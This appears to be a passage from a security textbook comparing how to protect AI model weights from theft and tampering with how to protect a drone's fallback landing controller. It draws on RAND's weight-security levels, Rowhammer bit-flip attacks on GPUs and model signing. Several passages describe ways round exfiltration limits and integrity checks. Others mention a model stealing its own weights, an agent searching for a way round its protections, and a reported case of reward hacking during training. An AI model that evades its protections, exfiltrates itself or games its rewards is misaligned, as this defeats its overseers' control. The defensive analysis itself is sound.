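Model weights are also much larger than the landing controller and change more often. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and the developer loads them into the memory of many graphics chips and replaces them with each new version. The landing controller shares 2 megabytes of flash memory with the rest of the autopilot and could stay the same for years, so the company can lock it in a chip that only a technician can unlock. A developer who had to unlock every server in person before each release would soon leave the locks open, as the refinery did with its key switch.

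On the other hand, a huge file is hard to smuggle out. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the network lets out at most 1 megabyte a second:

2,000,000 megabytes ÷ 1 megabyte per second = 2,000,000 seconds, or about 23 days

That gives the staff over three weeks to notice. Under the same limit, the drone's entire firmware would get out in two seconds, which is harmless because the firmware is public. The private key that signs the firmware might be only 32 bytes long and would get out almost instantly, so a limit on outgoing data does not protect the one secret the fallback depends on. Know-how is just as hard to contain. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a person can give away some training methods in a short conversation.

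RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would not work and would badly disrupt legitimate use. The supporters have the stronger case as long as the weights are large and ordinary traffic is small. But a popular model sends out a lot of text, and a thief could try to hide the weights in it.

A developer cannot undo the theft of model weights. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. By contrast, the drone company can repair a damaged landing controller in minutes if someone notices the damage before the drone needs the controller. Checking the landing code's hash before every takeoff therefore protects the drone, whereas a daily check that the weights are still there would not reveal that someone had copied them.

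RAND recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, because every extra copy is another target, whereas a recovery image is safer with more copies in more places. At level 5, RAND recommends encryption keys that nobody can recover if they are lost, and would rather leave a serious fault unrepaired than connect an outside device to the isolated network. These policies are reasonable for a secret worth hundreds of millions of dollars, but if the company encrypted its landing code under the same key policy, one lost key could leave the drone unable to land.

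### What each mechanism protects

Encryption stops an intruder from reading a file, but the intruder can still erase it. It also has a gap, because a computer normally has to decrypt the weights in order to use them. Confidential computing narrows this gap as follows:

1. The processor sets aside a region of memory that the computer's own operating system and administrators cannot read.
2. It uses remote attestation to report which software is loaded there.
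3. A key server, usually run by the owner of the weights, checks the report and releases the decryption key only to approved software.
4. The software decrypts the weights inside the protected region and runs the model there.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next important step for weight security, though RAND judged it not ready for production in mid-2024. It wouldn't help the drone land, because whoever controls the computer can still switch the protected program off or never start it, and that is the attack that matters for a landing controller.

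The fallback's protections also do little against theft. Any program with read access can copy a write-protected file. A forced reset may interrupt a slow theft, but it cannot recover weights that have already been copied elsewhere.

Access control helps protect both model weights and a fallback layer. RAND notes that most people and programs that use a model don't need to read its weights freely, because they can send the model questions through a restricted program. Similarly, the drone's flight controller accepts nothing from the agent except destinations. A developer can require two people to approve any access to the weights, and the drone company can require two people to sign any new landing code.

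Hashes and signatures also indirectly help keep the weights secret. Some program has to enforce the limit on outgoing data, and an intruder who alters that program can remove the limit. RAND level 3 therefore includes frequently comparing the servers' configuration with a "gold image", which is much like the drone's recovery image.

### Damaging a model by flipping one bit

The weights also need protection from tampering, which RAND's study did not cover. In a proposal for regulating AI, Anthropic (2026) classes both the theft and the malicious modification of a model's weights as critical safety incidents.

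An attacker may be able to change the weights without having permission to write to them. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated this on an Nvidia A6000 graphics card using Rowhammer, a known weakness of the usual kind of working memory. Each memory cell stores a bit as an electric charge, which leaks away, so the chip refreshes it many times a second. Reading one row of cells over and over makes nearby rows leak faster, and a bit may flip before its next refresh.

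In the experiment, the attacker was an ordinary user who took turns on the card with the victim, an arrangement that some cloud services allow. The attack had four steps:

1. The attacker hammered memory of their own until they found bits that flipped.
2. They released the piece of memory containing one of those bits, but kept the rows near it.
3. The victim's program loaded a model, and the memory manager reused the released piece for its weights.
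4. The attacker hammered the nearby rows again and flipped the bit, which now belonged to the victim.

The memory chips had a defence that refreshed the neighbours of heavily used rows, but it could apparently track only 16 rows in each bank, a section of the chip. The researchers bypassed it by hammering 17 or more rows at once. They found only eight bits that would flip across the four banks they tested.

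Which bit flips makes a great difference. The models stored each weight in 16 bits: a sign, five exponent bits that make up a number E, and ten fraction bits that make up a number m. For ordinary values,

weight = ± 2^(E − 15) × (1 + m/1024)

The highest exponent bit adds 16 to E, so flipping it from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655, and its effect far exceeds that of the weights around it. Two of the bits the researchers used were in the fraction, where a flip changed a weight by at most about 6%.

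Lin and colleagues attacked five well-known image-recognition models. A single flip in the highest exponent bit cut their average accuracy from 71% to about 0.1%. The lower figure averages the worst result from 50 attempts on each model. Those 50 attempts took about half an hour, but eight were enough on average to destroy over 99% of the accuracy. Flips in the fraction had almost no effect.

The attack had limits. The researchers had turned off error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits so that the card can repair a single flip. Turning it on slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% and used about 6.5% of the memory. They found no flips on an RTX 3080 or on an A100, a data-centre card with a different type of memory. Nvidia's confidential computing would also have blocked the attack, because it gives each customer at least one whole card, so the attacker and the victim no longer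 share a memory bank. It is a tool for secrecy, and it protects integrity here only because of that separation.

Error correction protects against bit flips less well than it first seemed. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) hammered the crucial rows harder than the decoys. On the same model of card, with error correction off, they got 114,488 flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 in the earlier work. The correction code can repair one flipped bit in each 16-byte block and detect two, but three can cause it to correct the data wrongly.

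With error correction on, the A6000 had an uncorrectable double error about once an hour. Each one made the card unusable until a reset, and recovery in a cloud can take up to 20 minutes. With correction still on, the researchers also gained full administrator rights on the machine, partly because the card kept running for about 10 milliseconds after it detected a double error, long enough for the attacker's program to use the corrupted data.

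Rowhammer matters for fallbacks too, because researchers first found it in the memory of ordinary processors. A hypervisor can block every write to the landing controller's memory, but hammering a neighbouring row can flip bits there without writing to it. Write-protected flash protects the stored code but not a copy in working memory. The drone's separate flight controller is safer because it has its own memory, which the agent's programs can't hammer.

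### Signed models

A developer can sign weights much as Google signs a Chromebook's firmware. The signing program computes a hash of each file in the model and signs the list of hashes. Anyone who downloads the model can then check the files against the signed list before loading them. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a free tool for this in April 2025, and Nvidia has used the method for models in its own catalogue. Signing is voluntary, and a signature only helps users who check it.

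There is some reason to skip hashing, because 2 terabytes takes about 17 minutes at 2 gigabytes a second, although several processors can share the work. The drone's 2 megabytes would take about a millisecond at that speed.

As with firmware, a valid signature doesn't prove that a model is safe. If somebody tampered with the training data, or the model learned something dangerous, the developer will have signed the flawed model. The signature check covers the files but not the copy in the graphics card's memory, so it wouldn't detect a Rowhammer attack that ruined the loaded model. Reloading the weights from the checked files would repair the damage, so a clean signed copy is worth keeping.

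### Why a clean copy of the weights is not a fallback

Restoring the weights from a verified copy brings back the learned system exactly as it was. This is the right remedy if an intruder or a flipped bit changed the weights, but it doesn't help if the original weights caused the problem.

Anthropic needed an older copy for that reason in February 2026. While training its Mythos Preview model, it found signs of reward hacking (earning training rewards without properly doing the task). For example, the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code on tasks that never mentioned one. Anthropic went back to a copy from three days earlier, before the model had learned this behaviour. It also changed the training tasks, because the same training could have produced the behaviour again.

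The delivery drone's neural network shows that size isn't the obstacle. If it is an ordinary fully connected network, with 15 inputs, inner layers of 64 and 32 units and 4 outputs, it has

(15 × 64 + 64) + (64 × 32 + 32) + (32 × 4 + 4) = 3,236 weights

At 4 bytes each, the network's weights take up about 13 kilobytes, and the company could easily keep them in write-protected memory. But if the network loses control in a strong gust, a perfect copy of it will probably lose control in the same gust. The landing controller can help because it works differently.

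A year without a crash is a good reason to return to last year's network when a new version performs poorly, but not enough reason to use it as the fallback. Those flights are evidence only about the conditions the drone met that year, and the old network may share the new one's blind spots if the company trained both on similar data. Restoring old weights is a worse fallback for a level 3 agent that was searching for a way round its protections, because the restored agent would be inclined to search again. The company should therefore keep both a verified copy of the weights and the landing controller, and never treat one as a substitute for the other.

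### The two tasks side by side

| Asset | Main property | Main attacker | Typical mechanism | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights (theft) | Confidentiality | States, criminals, insiders or the model itself | Encryption, limits on outgoing data, confidential computing | Others can run the model indefinitely, without safeguards |
| Model weights (tampering) | Integrity | Suppliers, intruders or other users of the same hardware | Signatures, error-correcting memory, unshared hardware | The model misbehaves until someone reloads clean weights |
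| Fallback code, settings and trigger | Integrity and availability | The learned system, or software that has hijacked it | Write protection, forced resets, separate hardware | The drone cannot land safely |
| Recovery image | Integrity and availability | The same, or a careless administrator | Write protection, offline copies, signature checks | The company restores altered software, or has nothing to restore |
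| Signing keys | Confidentiality | Intruders and insiders | Offline signing, approval by two people | Altered software or weights pass as genuine |
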